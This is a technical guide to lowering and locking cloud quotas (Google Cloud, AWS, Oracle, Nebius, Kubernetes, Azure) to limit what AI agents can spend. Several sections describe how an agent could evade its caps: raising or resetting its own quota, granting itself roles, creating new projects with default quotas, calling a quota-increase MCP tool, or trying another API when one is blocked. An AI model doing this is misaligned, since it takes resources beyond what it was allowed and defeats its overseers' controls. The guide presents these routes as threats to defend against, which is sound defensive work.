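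Customers can also use the Cloud Quotas API to request decreases for a project, a folder or a whole organisation, whereas most increases have to be for a single project. In the `gcloud` command, `--folder` or `--organization` replaces `--project`. An account holder could put all the agents' projects in one folder and request the decrease for that folder.

It is less clear whether a quota value set on a folder applies to each project inside it or to all of them together. If five agents each have a project in the folder, a value of 24 could allow them 24 vCPUs each, for a total of 120, or 24 between them. Google's entry for the processor quota gives its container type as PROJECT, which suggests that the value applies to each project. The account holder can check the QuotaInfo in one of the agents' projects after the change, and should keep the project-level cap until the QuotaInfo shows the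 intended value.

### BigQuery's daily query quota

BigQuery's `QueryUsagePerDay` rate quota limits daily usage, which caps spending under on-demand pricing. The current default is 200 TiB per project, which Google Cloud announced would replace the unlimited default from 1 September 2025. The per-user quota, `QueryUsagePerUserPerDay`, is still unlimited by default.

The account holder can change BigQuery's daily query quotas in the console by filtering the list for the BigQuery API and selecting "Query usage per day", which covers the whole project, or "Query usage per day per user". If "Unlimited" is selected in the dialog, they deselect it before entering a number in TiB. Limiting an agent to 1 TiB a day cuts the project quota by 99.5 per cent, so a script that makes the same change needs to waive the check on large percentage cuts.

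In a project that only the agent uses, lowering the project quota is safer than lowering the per-user quota. The project quota covers all service accounts together, while the per-user quota applies to each one separately, so an agent with access to three accounts could process three times the per-user limit.

When a query would exceed a custom quota, BigQuery returns the error `usageQuotaExceeded`. The message includes the quota's name and a statement that an administrator set it. An account holder can instruct the agent to stop and report when it sees this message, since retrying the query won't help until the quota resets or someone raises it.

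### Terraform and the "already exists" errors

Terraform creates resources from files, so a team can review quota caps and keep them under version control. This makes it easy to see the caps on each agent's project and who changed them. Terraform can set the caps through either the Service Usage API or the newer Cloud Quotas API, and the error for a cap that already exists differs between them.

The older way to lower a quota uses Terraform's consumer override resource, `google_service_usage_consumer_quota_override`. *ConsumerQuotaOverride* (2026), a page in the manual for Pulumi, a similar tool, still marks the resource as beta in October 2026. One of the page's examples limits N2 machines to 8 vCPUs in us-central1, with `force` set to true so that the decrease goes through.

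The Terraform resource needs the quota's metric and its limit, which is a short form of the unit. Computas' *Google Cloud quotas*, a guide from an IT consultancy, explains that the console can show the metric in an extra column but doesn't show the limit. The guide gets the limit from the console's network traffic, but it's easier to get it from Google's API responses, which include the unit. For the processor quota, the unit `1/{project}/{region}` becomes `/project/region` in Terraform.

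The writer used the resource to cap BigQuery at 100 TB a day for a project and 5 TB for each user. At the prices he assumed, 100 TB of queries would cost about $500. When he applied the files, Google returned error 409, "already exists", because he had earlier tried out the same caps in the console. Those overrides weren't in Terraform's record of the resources it had created, so it tried to create them again. According to Computas, the error usually means that someone manages the quota in the console or in another set of Terraform files.

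Typing the default value back into the console didn't solve the problem. The writer had to use the console's reset function before Terraform could create the override. The project has no cap between the reset and the next Terraform run, so the account holder should suspend the agent's credentials first, or at least make both changes while the agent is idle.

The newer way uses `google_cloud_quotas_quota_preference`, which creates a QuotaPreference. On a forum run by HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, a user described a similar problem in *Big Query Daily Quota Update*. They had set BigQuery's daily quota, removed the block from the Terraform file and later put it back. Google then returned error 400 because a preference with that ID already existed.

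Nobody answered the post, but the likely cause is that the Cloud Quotas API has no way to delete a QuotaPreference. Removing the block removes the preference from Terraform's state but not from Google Cloud. The usual remedy is to import the existing preference into Terraform's state so that Terraform can update it. For the same reason, deleting a cap from the Terraform file may not return the quota to its old value. The QuotaInfo shows which value is in force.

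## Keeping a lowered quota from rising again

A cap that works when the account holder sets it can be gone a month later. Sometimes the provider raises the quota automatically as use grows. Otherwise, someone with the right permission, possibly the agent itself, raises or removes the cap.

### Google's quota adjuster

Google Cloud's quota adjuster is a setting that requests quota increases for the customer. It became generally available in May 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas release notes*. When the setting is on, Google checks whether peak use has come close to a quota. If it has, the adjuster requests an increase, typically of 10 to 20 per cent, and Google approves it if possible. The adjuster never requests a decrease.

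Google Cloud states that the adjuster submits no requests for a quota that has a "manual quota cap". The guide doesn't define that term, but an override or a lower QuotaPreference presumably counts, so the agent's cap of 24 vCPUs should stay at 24 even in a project where the adjuster is on.

The risk is in quotas the account holder didn't cap. Suppose an agent's project has an uncapped disk quota of 5,000 GB, and a faulty loop keeps creating disks. Each time use nears the quota, the adjuster may raise it, which lets the loop continue. Five increases of 15 per cent would bring the quota to 10,057 GB, about double where it started. At the illustrative $0.10 per gigabyte a month, the largest possible disk bill would rise from $500 a month to just over $1,000. Doubling would take eight increases of 10 per cent, or four of 20 per cent. Google doesn't give the length of the period it checks, so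 the account holder can't work out how many days doubling would take.

Google's list of quotas the adjuster supports includes processors, GPUs, disk space, Cloud Run processors and requests to AI models, but not BigQuery's daily query quota. Google can add quotas to the list, and the adjuster then starts to manage them in every project where it is already on. An uncapped quota that holds steady today could therefore start to rise later without anyone changing a setting.

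A new agent's project probably can't use the adjuster at first, because Google offers the option only where there is enough usage history to predict demand. That protection wears off as the agent works. The account holder should therefore turn the adjuster off explicitly:

```
gcloud beta quotas adjuster settings update \
  --project=agent-project \
  --enablement=disabled
```

Replacing `--project` with `--folder` or `--organization` disables the adjuster at that level. Google has offered this option in preview since January 2026. The console switch, on the "Configurations" tab of the quotas page, works only for a single project.

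According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, a project without its own setting inherits one from the nearest folder or organisation that has one. Disabling the adjuster on a folder is therefore a convenient way to cover future agents' projects. But a setting made directly on a project appears to take precedence, so someone could still turn the adjuster on for one project in the folder. Running the same command with `describe` instead of `update`, and without the last flag, shows the current status.

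### Automatic increases on AWS

AWS (2025) announced on 25 November that its version, Service Quotas Automatic Management, could now raise quotas as well as send notifications. The feature is off until a customer starts it, and AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes two modes. In Notify Only mode, AWS sends a message when use reaches 80 per cent of a quota and again at 95 per cent. In Notify and Auto-Adjust mode, AWS also requests an increase once use passes 80 per cent.

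An automatic request doesn't create a support case, so it skips the human review that AWS describes for manual requests. Only some quotas qualify, and AWS may reject a request without giving a detailed reason.

Notify Only is the better mode for an agent's account. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, a notification typically arrives within an hour of use reaching the threshold. AWS's billing data can be a day old, so a warning that a quota is nearly full may be the first sign that an agent is stuck in a loop. The feature can take up to 24 hours to start, so the account holder should turn it on before the agent begins work.

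cloudonaut's *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* gives the command that turns on notifications:

```
aws service-quotas start-auto-management \
  --opt-in-level ACCOUNT \
  --opt-in-type NotifyOnly
```

With `NotifyAndAdjust` as the last value, the same command turns on automatic increases. Neither Terraform nor AWS's own template tool could enable the feature when cloudonaut wrote the guide, so a team that reviews its settings in files won't see it there. To turn it off, the account holder opens "Automatic Management" in the Service Quotas console and chooses "Stop Automatic Management". The equivalent command in AWS's *Stopping Service Quotas Automatic Management* specifies a region, so the account holder may need to check every region where someone might have started the feature. The account holder can also exclude individual quotas, but this stops notifications for those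 quotas too, according to AWS's *Excluding service quotas from Service Quotas Automatic Management*.

Turning off Automatic Management doesn't prevent every increase. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* says that EC2 automatically raises a customer's quotas for ordinary virtual machines based on use, and describes no way to opt out. In the guide's version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default for standard machines is 5 vCPUs in each region. That would be a tight limit for an agent, but it may not last if the agent uses all of it. In *description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*, someone on AWS's community forum asked about the criteria for these increases. The reply was that the documentation doesn't seem to give any and that AWS support might not be able to either.

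If the quota rises, the account holder can't lower it again without AWS's help. A low EC2 quota is useful while it lasts, but it shouldn't be the only limit on an agent that runs for months.

### Who can remove a cap on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, the `serviceusage.quotas.update` permission allows both lowering and raising a quota. There is no separate permission for decreases only, so an account holder who lets an agent lower its own quotas also lets it raise them.

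Four standard roles include the permission by default: Owner, Editor, Quota Administrator and Service Usage Admin. Service Usage Admin is easy to overlook because it sounds as if it only covers turning APIs on and off. Google Cloud's *Service Usage roles and permissions* shows that the role covers both this and quota changes, so an agent with it could remove its caps and then re-enable services the account holder had disabled.

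| Permission | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `serviceusage.quotas.update` | Raise a cap or reset it |
| `cloudquotas.quotas.update` | Turn on the quota adjuster |
| `serviceusage.services.enable` | Turn a disabled API back on |
| `resourcemanager.projects.create` | Start a new project with default quotas |

Google's list of four roles doesn't include Compute Engine's own administrator roles. An agent that only manages machines can probably have one of these administrator roles instead, but the account holder should check the role's permissions before granting it.

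An agent can also get roles indirectly. Google Cloud applies a role granted on a folder to every project in the folder, and a role granted on the organisation to everything below it. The agent can therefore have the permission even if a search of its own project finds no risky roles. Google Cloud notes that a project's owners can give other users the Quota Administrator role, and an agent that can grant roles could give it to itself. If the agent can run software on its machines, the account holder should also check the service accounts attached to those machines, since the agent may be able to use their credentials.

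It is less clear whether Google reviews a return to the default. Its console guide says that quota adjustment requests are subject to review. But the Cloud Quotas API treats any value below the reset value as a decrease, and the console's reset function and an alpha `gcloud` command remove an override. Nothing in Google's descriptions suggests that a person checks these changes, so it is safer to assume that anyone with the permission can restore the default without waiting, and that only values above the default need approval.

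### Blocking changes from above the project

The simplest protection is to withhold the agent's permission to raise the quota, but a colleague could later give the agent a broader role to fix an unrelated problem. An organisation can guard against that with a rule set above the project level.

In Google Cloud, an IAM deny policy blocks a permission for chosen identities, whatever roles they have. A deny policy on `serviceusage.quotas.update` for the agent's identity would still apply if someone made the agent an Editor. The permission name has to be exact, but Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies* gives it as `serviceusage.quota.update`, without the "s" in Google's list of roles, so the account holder should test the policy after creating it.

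Google also lets organisations restrict the quota values themselves, through custom constraints on QuotaPreferences, which it announced as a preview in May 2025. One of Google's examples blocks every change to the processor quota of one project. An account holder could set all the caps and then freeze them with a constraint like this one. Leaving the quota ID out of the condition would extend the freeze to all of Compute Engine's quotas, so there would be no need to write a constraint for each machine family. The policy can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

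Another of Google's examples allows changes to the processor quota as long as the new value is 25 or less. Copying it could cause two problems:

- The example uses the action ALLOW, which blocks every case that the condition doesn't cover. The account holder could no longer create or change a preference for any other quota, even to lower it.
- The value -1 means "unlimited" and is less than 25, so the condition as written lets it through. Google might still refuse the request, but the constraint wouldn't.

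A DENY action for values above 25 or below 0 avoids both problems, but it still lets someone raise the quota from 0 to 25 in each region the account holder has closed. With three closed regions, that adds up to 75 vCPUs, so a complete freeze is safer for an agent whose needs are stable.

According to Google Cloud, neither constraint applies to quota changes made through the console or the Service Usage API, because those changes don't go through a QuotaPreference. An agent blocked by a constraint in one API could therefore try the other. Google recommends a deny policy to block changes through the Service Usage API, and the policy should also block changes in the console, since they need the same permission. The constraints are then mainly a second barrier, useful because removing one requires a role on the whole organisation, which an agent confined to one project shouldn't have.

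### The Cloud Quotas MCP server

Google now offers AI agents a ready-made way to request more quota. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services, and an MCP server gives an application tools that each perform one kind of action. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* describes one that works with applications such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini CLI. The server becomes available when a customer enables the Cloud Quotas API, so an account holder who enabled that API to set the caps has also made the server available.

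Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists five tools. Three read the quotas, the customer's quota preferences and the quota adjuster's settings. `create_quota_increase_request` requests a higher value, and `update_quota_adjuster_settings` turns the adjuster on or off. One of Google's sample instructions tells an agent to request a quota increase to 16 for a type of GPU in us-central1.

The server doesn't give an agent any permission that its identity lacks. The agent needs `mcp.tools.call` to use any tool, and further permissions to create or update quota preferences. But the server makes requesting an increase a more obvious next step. An agent that gets a quota error and has a tool for requesting more quota may treat the cap as a routine obstacle, even if it understands its task. Most cloud customers should respond to a quota error by asking for an increase, and the agent's model probably learned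 from many guides that recommend this.

Google recommends a separate identity for agents that use MCP tools, so that the customer can control and monitor their access. It also suggests IAM deny policies, which can block a tool based on the identity, the tool's name, the application or whether the tool is read-only. For a capped agent, the most useful rule blocks every tool on this server that isn't read-only. The agent can then still look up its own limits and plan jobs to fit them, such as keeping a job within the 24 vCPUs it has available. An account holder can also choose Google's read-only access scope for the server when connecting the agent.

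Some agent applications ask a person for approval only before they use a tool labelled as destructive. Google labels the adjuster tool as neither read-only nor destructive, and the *MCP Tools Reference* page on the increase tool lists the same labels. Both tools could run in these applications without a person's approval, so the account holder should instead require approval for any tool not labelled read-only.

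### Why the agent must not create projects

An agent that can't change its quotas could still get around them by creating a new project with default quotas. If those were 100 vCPUs in each of ten regions, the agent could go from 24 vCPUs to 1,000. This wouldn't look like an attempt to evade a limit, since developers often create projects to keep work separate.

Creating a project requires the `resourcemanager.projects.create` permission, which is part of the Project Creator role. A new project belongs to a folder or to the organisation, so a deny policy attached only to the agent's existing project wouldn't stop the agent from creating another one. The account holder needs to attach the policy to the organisation. An agent that works through a person's login needs particular care because it has that person's roles, and an engineer can probably create projects.

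Restricting billing access provides a second barrier, because paid resources require a project with billing enabled. An agent that can't link a new project to the company's billing account can't run up much of a bill there. The account holder should withhold permission to create projects and to link them to billing, along with access to any existing project that still has default quotas.

### Checking that the cap still holds

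The first check is to read the limit that Google is enforcing, which `gcloud quotas info list` returns for each quota in a service. One quota can have several values. In an example from Google Cloud, one GPU quota is 30 for one type of GPU in us-central1, 100 for other types in that region, 10 for another type elsewhere and 50 for everything else. A script that reads only the first value would miss the other three.

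The list of quota preferences is less reliable. Google says that the console doesn't create QuotaPreferences, so a preference might still show 24 after someone has changed the quota there. However, Google's reference for the increase tool includes a label for preferences "Created through Cloud Console", so its documentation is inconsistent. The list is still useful for finding requests that Google hasn't finished processing, which can be filtered with `reconciling=true`. A pending request for 100 vCPUs in the agent's project means the cap may soon rise.

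The second check is to exceed the cap by one vCPU. Suppose the agent is idle and its three machines are using 12 of the 24 vCPUs. The account holder fills the cap by starting two E2 machines, one with 8 vCPUs and one with 4, then requests an N1 machine with one vCPU. N1 and E2 machines share a quota, so Google should refuse the last request. This is a stricter test than requesting one very large machine, which would fail even if the real limit were 30. At $0.05 per vCPU-hour, running the extra 12 vCPUs for five minutes costs 5 cents. The error message should refer to the processor quota, not a lack of hardware or the project's total across regions.

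The same method works on AWS, but the account holder should wait until the earlier test machines are running, because EC2 doesn't count machines that are still starting.

The account holder should also use the agent's credentials to try to raise the cap from 24 to 25. Google should refuse with a permission error or, if a constraint is in force, with a message that the organisation's policy denied the operation. An error that the preference already exists means only that the request should have been an update, so it doesn't show whether the agent can raise the cap. If the change goes through, the account holder has found a gap, and the agent has gained only one vCPU. The account holder should also try to create a project with the same credentials, to test whether the agent could get around the cap that way.

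The account holder also needs a record of changes. The "Increase Requests" tab of Google's quotas page shows manual and automatic requests, and filtering by the type "Auto" shows only those from the adjuster. Google also has an alert template that sends a message whenever the adjuster makes a request. Google lists centralised audit logging as a feature of its MCP servers. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity, because the log can't show whether the agent or a colleague asked for more quota if they share a login.

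AWS keeps a history of requests for each quota. According to AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange*, each record can include the identity that made the request, and the label "AutomaticManagement" marks requests that AWS created automatically. The documentation doesn't say whether EC2's own usage-based increases appear there, so an account holder who relies on the history alone might miss them.

For that reason, a script should also compare the actual values with a saved list of intended ones. The script needs only permission to read quotas, and it should run outside the agent's project, where the agent can't edit the list or stop the script. It should list the organisation's projects too, since checking one project's quotas won't reveal that a second project exists. A script that restores missing caps automatically would need permission to change quotas, so the agent must not have access to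 its credentials.

How often to run the comparison depends on how much the agent could spend between runs. In Google's sample project, the defaults came to 500 vCPUs across four regions. If someone reset every cap to its default just after a daily check, the agent could spend up to $600 on processors before the next one, at $0.05 per vCPU-hour. With an hourly check, it could spend at most $25.

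## Oracle Cloud and other providers whose customers write their own quotas

Oracle Cloud lets an administrator set the quotas for a whole family of resources to zero in one line, then raise only those the agent needs. On Google Cloud, an account holder lowers quotas one at a time, because each preference in the command names a single quota ID, and any quota they miss keeps its default. The GPU provider Nebius and the cluster software Kubernetes also let customers set their own limits, but neither has an equivalent of Oracle's one line.

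### Service limits and compartment quotas

Oracle calls a customer's whole account a tenancy and divides it into compartments, so an agent can have its own. Oracle sets the service limits that apply to the agent, and the customer's administrators write compartment quotas beneath them, according to Oracle's *Overview of Compartment Quotas*. A service limit always takes precedence, so a quota above it has no effect.

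Oracle may raise service limits automatically as a customer's use grows, according to Oracle's *Service Limits*. A compartment quota doesn't rise with them, so an agent capped at 12 processor cores stays capped at 12 when the service limit goes from 100 to 200. But an administrator can raise the quota, up to the service limit, without asking Oracle.

### The three statements and how they combine

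Oracle's *Quota Policy Syntax* gives three kinds of statement:

- `set` fixes the maximum amount of a resource that a compartment can use.
- `zero` removes access to the resource.
- `unset` removes the customer's quota, which leaves only the service limit.

Each statement includes a family of resources, such as `compute-core` for processors, and the compartment it applies to. It can also include one quota name from the family, or a wildcard such as `/standard*/` that matches several. A condition at the end can restrict the statement to one region or one availability domain (a separate data centre within a region).

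Within a policy, a later statement replaces an earlier one for the same resource. An administrator who sets a quota of 12 and then zeroes the whole family on the next line therefore leaves the agent with a quota of zero. If two policies cover the same resource, Oracle applies the more restrictive one, so a colleague can't raise the agent's cap by adding a second policy with a higher number, and would have to edit or delete the original.

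Oracle's *Details for the Quotas Service* lists separate permissions for QUOTA_CREATE, QUOTA_UPDATE and QUOTA_DELETE. An agent with QUOTA_UPDATE or QUOTA_DELETE could remove its own cap. QUOTA_CREATE alone should only let it add tighter limits, but it could then set the quota to zero for a service that colleagues depend on, so it is best to withhold all three. The `manage` permission level includes them, and so does a broad grant such as `manage all-resources in tenancy`. An agent needs only `read` to plan within its limits.

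An administrator can also lock a quota policy, as Oracle's *oci_limits_quota* describes for Terraform users. However, Oracle's *Limits Quotas Functions* shows that the commands for updating and deleting a policy have a setting to override locks. A lock therefore helps prevent a colleague's mistake, but it does not replace withholding permissions from the agent.

### A policy for an agent's compartment

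Oracle counts processors in OCPUs. On its x86 machines, including the E4 series, one OCPU provides two vCPUs, so the earlier cap of 24 vCPUs becomes 12 OCPUs. The following policy allows an agent 12 OCPUs of E4 machines and 96 GB of memory in one availability domain in Phoenix, and no other machines anywhere:

```
zero compute-core quotas in compartment agent
set compute-core quota standard-e4-core-count to 12 in compartment agent where request.ad = 'us-phoenix-1-ad-2'
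zero compute-memory quotas in compartment agent
set compute-memory quota standard-e4-memory-count to 96 in compartment agent where request.ad = 'us-phoenix-1-ad-2'
```

The first line blocks every machine type that has a processor quota, and the second allows one series. The other two lines do the same for memory, which Oracle counts separately.

Without the condition, the agent could use far more than 12 OCPUs, because Oracle applies processor quotas to each availability domain. In a region with three of them, such as Phoenix, a quota of 12 allows 36 OCPUs, or 72 vCPUs. At the illustrative price of $0.05 per vCPU-hour, the 48-hour exposure would be $172.80 instead of $57.60. Oracle's *Sample Quotas* describes a similar quota of 240 OCPUs as a total for all regions and availability domains, which contradicts the syntax guide. It is safer to assume that the number applies to each domain separately.

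An agent that spreads its three machines over three domains needs a different quota. Each machine has 4 vCPUs, or 2 OCPUs, and each domain needs room for a replacement. The administrator can set the quota to 4 with the condition `where request.region = 'us-phoenix-1'`, which allows 4 OCPUs in each domain and 12 in total. The administrator can lower the memory quota to 32 GB per domain in the same way.

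The customer's plan may also set a limit lower than the quota. For E4 machines, Oracle lists a default service limit of 2,000 OCPUs per domain for customers on its Universal Credits plan, but only 6 for those who pay as they go. A pay-as-you-go customer who writes a quota of 12 OCPUs would still get 6 until Oracle raised the limit.

The administrator can paste the policy into the console's "Quota Policies" page or create it with `oci limits quota create`. Oracle's *Creating a Quota* warns that a new policy can take up to 10 minutes to start working, so the administrator should wait that long before testing it.

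### Why the policy starts from zero

The `zero` lines make the policy an allowlist, so everything in the family is blocked unless the administrator allows it. Without them, any machine series the administrator forgot would keep its default service limit.

This is easy to get wrong because the table of processor quotas in Oracle's *Compute Quotas* leaves out the ordinary E5 and E6 machines, although both series have service limits. Quotas for E5 do exist. In *Compartment quota limitation issue while creating Compute instance in OCI Lab environment*, Koudi reported that Oracle Cloud refused a request in a lab, citing both `standard-e5-core-count` and `standard-e5-memory-count`.

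If a Universal Credits customer capped each series in the table individually, E5 and E6 would still keep their defaults of 384 OCPUs each per domain, a total of 1,536 vCPUs. An agent could spend $76.80 an hour on them in a single domain, or about $3,686 over 48 hours. The `zero` line should block both series even if the administrator doesn't know they exist.

Capacity reservations, which hold hardware for a customer to use later, are also easy to overlook. They have their own quotas in the same family, so capping only `standard-e4-core-count` may leave the agent able to reserve E4 processors. Setting the whole family to zero also sets the reservation quotas to zero.

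The allowlist covers only the families in the policy, so databases, email and disks each need their own `zero` or `set` line. Disks deserve particular attention because a Universal Credits customer can hold 100 TB of block volumes (virtual disks) in each domain by default, which would cost $10,000 a month at the earlier illustrative price of $0.10 per gigabyte a month. The console's limits page has a "Create Quota Policy Stub" option that generates a statement for any resource listed there, which saves looking up the names.

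### New machine types and the old compute family

Oracle regularly introduces new machine types, and a policy that already zeroes the family probably covers them, though Oracle doesn't say so explicitly. Oracle describes the `zero` form as setting every quota in a family to zero, and it keeps the statement as written instead of expanding it into a list of current quotas. Koudi's refusal is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it, because the lab's operator may have named E5 in the policy.

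Setting a quota family to zero can block a new machine type only if Oracle puts that type in the family. Until 2020, compute quotas counted machines of each individual type, in a family called `compute`. Oracle (2020) added quotas that count processors across a whole series and left the existing ones unchanged. Newer types don't support the old quotas, so `zero compute quotas`, which once blocked every machine type, now has no effect on an E4 machine.

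Anyone copying an older example should therefore check the family name. Oracle's announcement of compartment quotas includes an allowlist that starts with `zero compute quotas`, and using it today would leave the newer series unrestricted. When Oracle introduces a new series, an administrator can test the policy by requesting one small machine of that type in the agent's compartment.

### Several agents under one parent

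Compartments can contain other compartments, and use in a subcompartment counts towards the quota of the one above it, so a company can set a shared limit for its agents. If a compartment called `agents` has a quota of 24 OCPUs and contains three subcompartments, one per agent, with quotas of 12 each, any two agents can use their full quotas at once, but all three can't. Azure's quota groups also let subscriptions share quota.

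Because the ceiling is shared, an agent can't get more capacity by creating compartments inside `agents`, as it could by creating new projects on Google Cloud. Usage in the new compartments still counts towards the 24 OCPUs. The agent must not be able to create compartments elsewhere in the tenancy, unless a quota on the whole tenancy covers those too.

Oracle's rules for parent and child compartments are less clear when the parent's quota is zero. The syntax guide says that a parent's quota overrides a child's, which suggests that the child would get nothing. But in one of the guide's examples, the quota for Exadata database machines is set to zero across the tenancy and unset for a compartment called ProductionApp, and the guide says that ProductionApp gets all of them. The agent's policy above avoids the problem because all four lines apply to the same compartment. An administrator who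 wants to set the parent's quota to zero and unset the child's should test that policy first.

### Databases that grow after creation

An Oracle database that scales automatically could grow past its quota without a check. *Manage Resource Availability with Compartment Quotas* says that Oracle enforces quotas on its Autonomous AI Database only when someone creates a database or manually changes its processors or storage. Oracle's *Compartment Quotas* describes a similar rule for Base Database.

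If the agent doesn't need a database, `zero database quotas in compartment agent` prevents it from creating one. Otherwise, the administrator should create the database, turn off automatic scaling and withhold the permission to turn it back on.

### Turning a budget alert into a zero quota

Oracle's *Zero Quota Policy Creator Function* describes a ready-made way to combine a compartment quota with a monthly budget. When spending passes a threshold, the budget alert triggers a small program that writes a new policy. This policy sets the compartment's quotas to zero, by default for every service family that supports them. It overrides the agent's cap of 12 OCPUs because the more restrictive policy applies.

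The zero can come late. Oracle's guide to budgets calls them soft limits and says that it evaluates alerts every 24 hours. An alert can also use a forecast, which Oracle's *Creating a Budget Alert Rule* says it evaluates hourly:

**Forecast = (spending so far ÷ days so far) × days in the budget period**

Suppose the budget is $100 for a 30-day month and an agent spends $2 a day for three days. The forecast is $60. On the fourth day, the agent runs all 24 vCPUs and spends $28.80, bringing the total to $34.80 and the forecast to $261. A forecast alert should fire that day, while an alert on actual spending would not fire until the total passed $100 on the seventh day. The forecast needs at least three days of use, so it can't catch an agent that overspends on the first day of the month.

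The zero quota also doesn't stop machines that are already running. Oracle says the policy prevents new resources from being created, so an agent with 24 vCPUs running would keep spending $28.80 a day until someone shut them down. The program keeps daily spending from rising further, so it is more useful as a backstop for a compartment with a loose cap than for one with a tight cap.

The program also needs permission to manage quotas across the whole tenancy. An agent that could change the program's code or act under its identity could remove every cap, so the program belongs in a compartment that the agent can't reach. According to Oracle's announcement of the feature, an administrator lets the agent resume work by deleting the new policy, whose name starts with BUDGETS_ZERO_QUOTA.

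An earlier version of the recipe, Oracle's *Enforced budgets on OCI using functions and quotas*, is riskier to copy. Its sample code sets quotas to zero for the old `compute` family, so it wouldn't limit newer machines. It also applies to the whole tenancy, which would stop colleagues from creating databases.

### Nebius quota allowances

Nebius, a cloud provider that rents out GPUs for AI work, lets customers set separate quotas for each project in each region. Only users with the `admin` role can change them. Nebius invites customers to request a decrease if they want to limit use and costs. The console sends the new value as a request, which appears in the support centre, so an administrator should confirm that the change has taken effect before relying on it.

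The command-line tool can also create what Nebius calls a quota allowance from a project, a region, a quota name and a limit. If the project already has that quota, Nebius replaces the old value with the new one. According to Nebius, deleting an allowance resets its value, so an administrator who deletes the entry for GPUs to block them may restore the default instead. A new allocation can take several minutes.

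Nebius also lowers quotas automatically when a customer uses far less than the limit for a long time. It gives notice by email, usually two days ahead. It never lowers a quota below the default, so this can reverse an old, unneeded increase but won't produce a tight cap for an agent.

Reserved GPUs have a separate limit. Nebius' *Managing project limits for capacity block groups* explains that a project without its own limit can use the whole group of reserved GPUs. An administrator who lowers only the ordinary GPU quota could therefore let the agent use every GPU that colleagues had reserved. Setting the project's limit on the group to 0 blocks new use. Existing jobs keep running but can't restart once they stop.

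Selectel, a Russian provider, splits control much as Oracle does. Its *Project quotas and limits* says only technical support can change a project's limits, while users with certain roles can raise or lower the quotas within them.

### Kubernetes ResourceQuota

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines, on any cloud or on a company's own hardware. It divides a cluster into namespaces. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, an administrator can limit the total resources in each namespace with an object called a ResourceQuota. Kubernetes refuses a request to create a pod (a group of containers that run together) if the pod would exceed the quota.

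The check is on by default in most clusters but, as *Kubernetes ResourceQuota and LimitRange* points out, it does nothing in a namespace until someone creates a quota there. The following command, adapted from an example in Alauda's *Resource Quota*, gives an agent's namespace the same 24 vCPUs and up to 20 pods:

```
kubectl create resourcequota agent-quota \
  --namespace=agent \
  --hard=limits.cpu=24,limits.memory=96Gi,pods=20
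```

With this quota in place, Kubernetes rejects any pod that doesn't specify its processor and memory limits. An administrator can set default limits for pods that don't specify their own.

Anyone who can edit or delete ResourceQuota objects can remove the cap. Kubernetes' built-in `admin` role for a namespace doesn't include that permission, but `cluster-admin` does. An agent that can create namespaces could also make one without a quota. Lowering the quota doesn't affect pods that are already running, according to an older version of Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*.

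The quota's effect on the bill depends on whether the cluster can add machines. If the number of machines is fixed, the company pays for them whether or not the agent uses them, and the quota only protects other teams' share. If the cluster adds machines when pods don't fit, the quota limits how many it can add for the agent's pods. Some Kubernetes objects also create paid resources outside the cluster, such as load balancers and disks, which need their own quotas.

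A ResourceQuota is most useful on a cloud where the customer can't easily lower the provider's quota, but only if the agent works entirely through Kubernetes. If the agent also has credentials for the cloud account, it can order a machine directly from the provider without going through Kubernetes.

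## AWS and Azure, where lowering a quota is harder

AWS and Azure customers can request a higher quota on a web page or through an API, but not a lower one. To cap an agent at 24 vCPUs, an account holder can ask the provider's support staff, use one of two Azure features that approximate a lower quota, or build a substitute from other controls.

### Asking AWS for a decrease

In the AWS console, the customer enters the new number in a field labelled "Increase quota value". The number "must be greater than the current value", according to *Requesting a quota increase*, a page in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud guide.

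AWS documents its quota request API only for increases. AWS's *RequestServiceQuotaIncrease* (2019) defines the requested number as the "new, increased value", as does *request_service_quota_increase*, AWS's reference page for Python programmers. The first page gives a valid range of 0 to 10 billion, so a request for 24 vCPUs is well formed even in an account with a quota of 1,920, but the range is probably just a check on the number itself. Sending a request to find out could backfire in a new account, because if the quota there is 5, a request for 24 is an increase and AWS may grant it.

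Terraform users can easily believe they have lowered a quota when they haven't. Gruntwork's *Request AWS Quota Increase* documents a ready-made Terraform module and gives the example of an account with a quota of 30 NAT gateways, which connect private machines to the internet. If the customer asks for 25, the quota doesn't change and the output still shows 30, but a colleague who reviews only the Terraform file would see 25. The output also has no request number, which suggests that Terraform never sent the request, so the example doesn't show how AWS would have responded.

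The remaining option is to open a support case. The account holder asks for a decrease and gives the quota's exact name, the region and the new value, preferably with the quota's identifier from the Service Quotas console. Each region has a separate processor quota for each group of machine families, so the case may need to list many quotas.

AWS's quota guides don't cover this procedure or whether support staff will set a quota below the default. AWS does give some new and little-used accounts quotas below the default, but it chooses those values itself. An account holder should therefore not rely on a decrease until the lower value appears in the console.

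The agent shouldn't have the `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` permission. AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically, so the agent could use it to quickly undo a cap that took a support case to set.

### Asking Azure for a decrease

Azure's Quota API has an operation to "create or update" a quota, but it doesn't accept a lower value. A request to lower a quota fails with the error QuotaReductionNotSupported, which Microsoft explains as "Reducing quotas is not supported." An older version of the API has the same error.

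The alternative, again, is a support ticket. Anwar (2022), in *Decrease regional vCPUs*, wanted to lower a regional quota back to 10 cores after raising it to 16. A volunteer moderator told him to open a ticket, but added that it wasn't really necessary because Azure charges only for what a customer uses. That advice is sensible for someone who knows they won't use the extra cores, but an agent might use them.

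Anwar wanted to return to an earlier value, so the exchange doesn't show whether Microsoft would go below the default. A more recent case shows that Azure can at least enforce a very low quota. In *Unable to Resize VM*, Shane (2026) found that his quota for one machine family in the West US 2 region had fallen to 0 while he had 4 vCPUs in use, though he hadn't asked for the change. A Microsoft representative listed possible causes, such as a reduction applied to the subscription or a change in its type, and suggested raising the quota, resizing the machine and then reducing the quota again if required. This implies that Microsoft does accept some requests for a decrease.

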